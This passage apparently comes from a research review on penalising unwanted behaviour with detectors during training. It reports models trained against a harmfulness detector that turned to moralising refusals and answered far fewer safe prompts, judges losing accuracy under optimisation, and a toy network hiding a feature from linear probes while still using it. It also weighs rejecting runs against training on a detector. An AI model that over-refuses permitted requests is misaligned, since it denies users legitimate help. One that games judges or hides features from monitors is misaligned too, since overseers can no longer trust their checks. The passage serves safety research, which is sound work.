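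A model can also exploit a detector that still works. In a separate experiment, Fel and colleagues used a fixed model's reading of harmfulness as the whole reward, with only a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Harmful answers fell sharply at first. But after 400 updates on one model and 1,000 on another, both were answering harmful requests with long moralising speeches or repeated refusals. They answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts in a standard test, compared with 98% before training. The original probe could still recognise harmful content.

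### Checking the detector

A designer can keep a second detector out of the reward and use it to check the first. This works only if the two make different mistakes. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. All four were language models with the same instructions, so they probably shared weaknesses. A test that runs the code, or a person who reads samples, would be a more independent check.

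The judges' accuracy before training also poorly predicted which would stay accurate during it. They performed similarly on a fixed test, but the more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

Another possible remedy is to refit the probe, which Fel and colleagues found can restore accuracy. But they tested the refitted probes on recordings from the original model, so their results show that the trained network still represents familiar forbidden calls clearly, but don't show whether the probe would catch a new exploit. Refitting also needs fresh labels, which a designer can't supply for an exploit that nobody has noticed.

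Frequently refitting a detector and using it in training can make an unwanted feature harder to detect without stopping the network from using it. Fel and colleagues repeatedly located and removed an unwanted feature in a small network. When they did this at least every ten steps, the feature could no longer be detected with linear probes, but the network still used it, and a more flexible probe could recover it almost perfectly. They ran this experiment once, on a toy model, and leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

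Better design can make penalties more effective. Wong and colleagues used more sensitive detectors and easier training problems, together with either a stronger judge or, for probes, removal of flagged samples. In a medical chat task, these changes reduced sycophancy to the level of models trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, the improved judge eliminated the excess false facts, but the improved probe reduced them only slightly. Wong and colleagues still do not consider monitoring a substitute for a carefully designed environment.

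The designer can also leave the detector out of the reward and use it only to reject runs. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why this could work better. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a good model, and a detector passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If the designer trains new models until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being good. If the designer instead penalises models during training for failing the detector, and training can easily turn a bad model that fails into a bad model that passes, the chance probably stays near 10%.

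The same reasoning applies to runs on candidate shapings, but rejecting runs means doing more of them. In this example only 18% of runs pass, so the designer needs 5.6 runs on average to get one that does. Adding a second detector with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the chance that a passing model is good to 90%, but the designer would need about 11 runs. The gain is smaller if the two detectors' errors overlap, as they did for Wong and colleagues' judges. Rejection helps little when the detector is weak and few runs are good. If 1% of models are good and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

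The post's argument is a calculation, not an experiment, and assumes that each new run is an independent draw. A designer who keeps adjusting the shaping until a run passes is also optimising against the detector, though much more slowly than training would. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held back from it, and that what a designer holds back determines what they can still measure afterwards.
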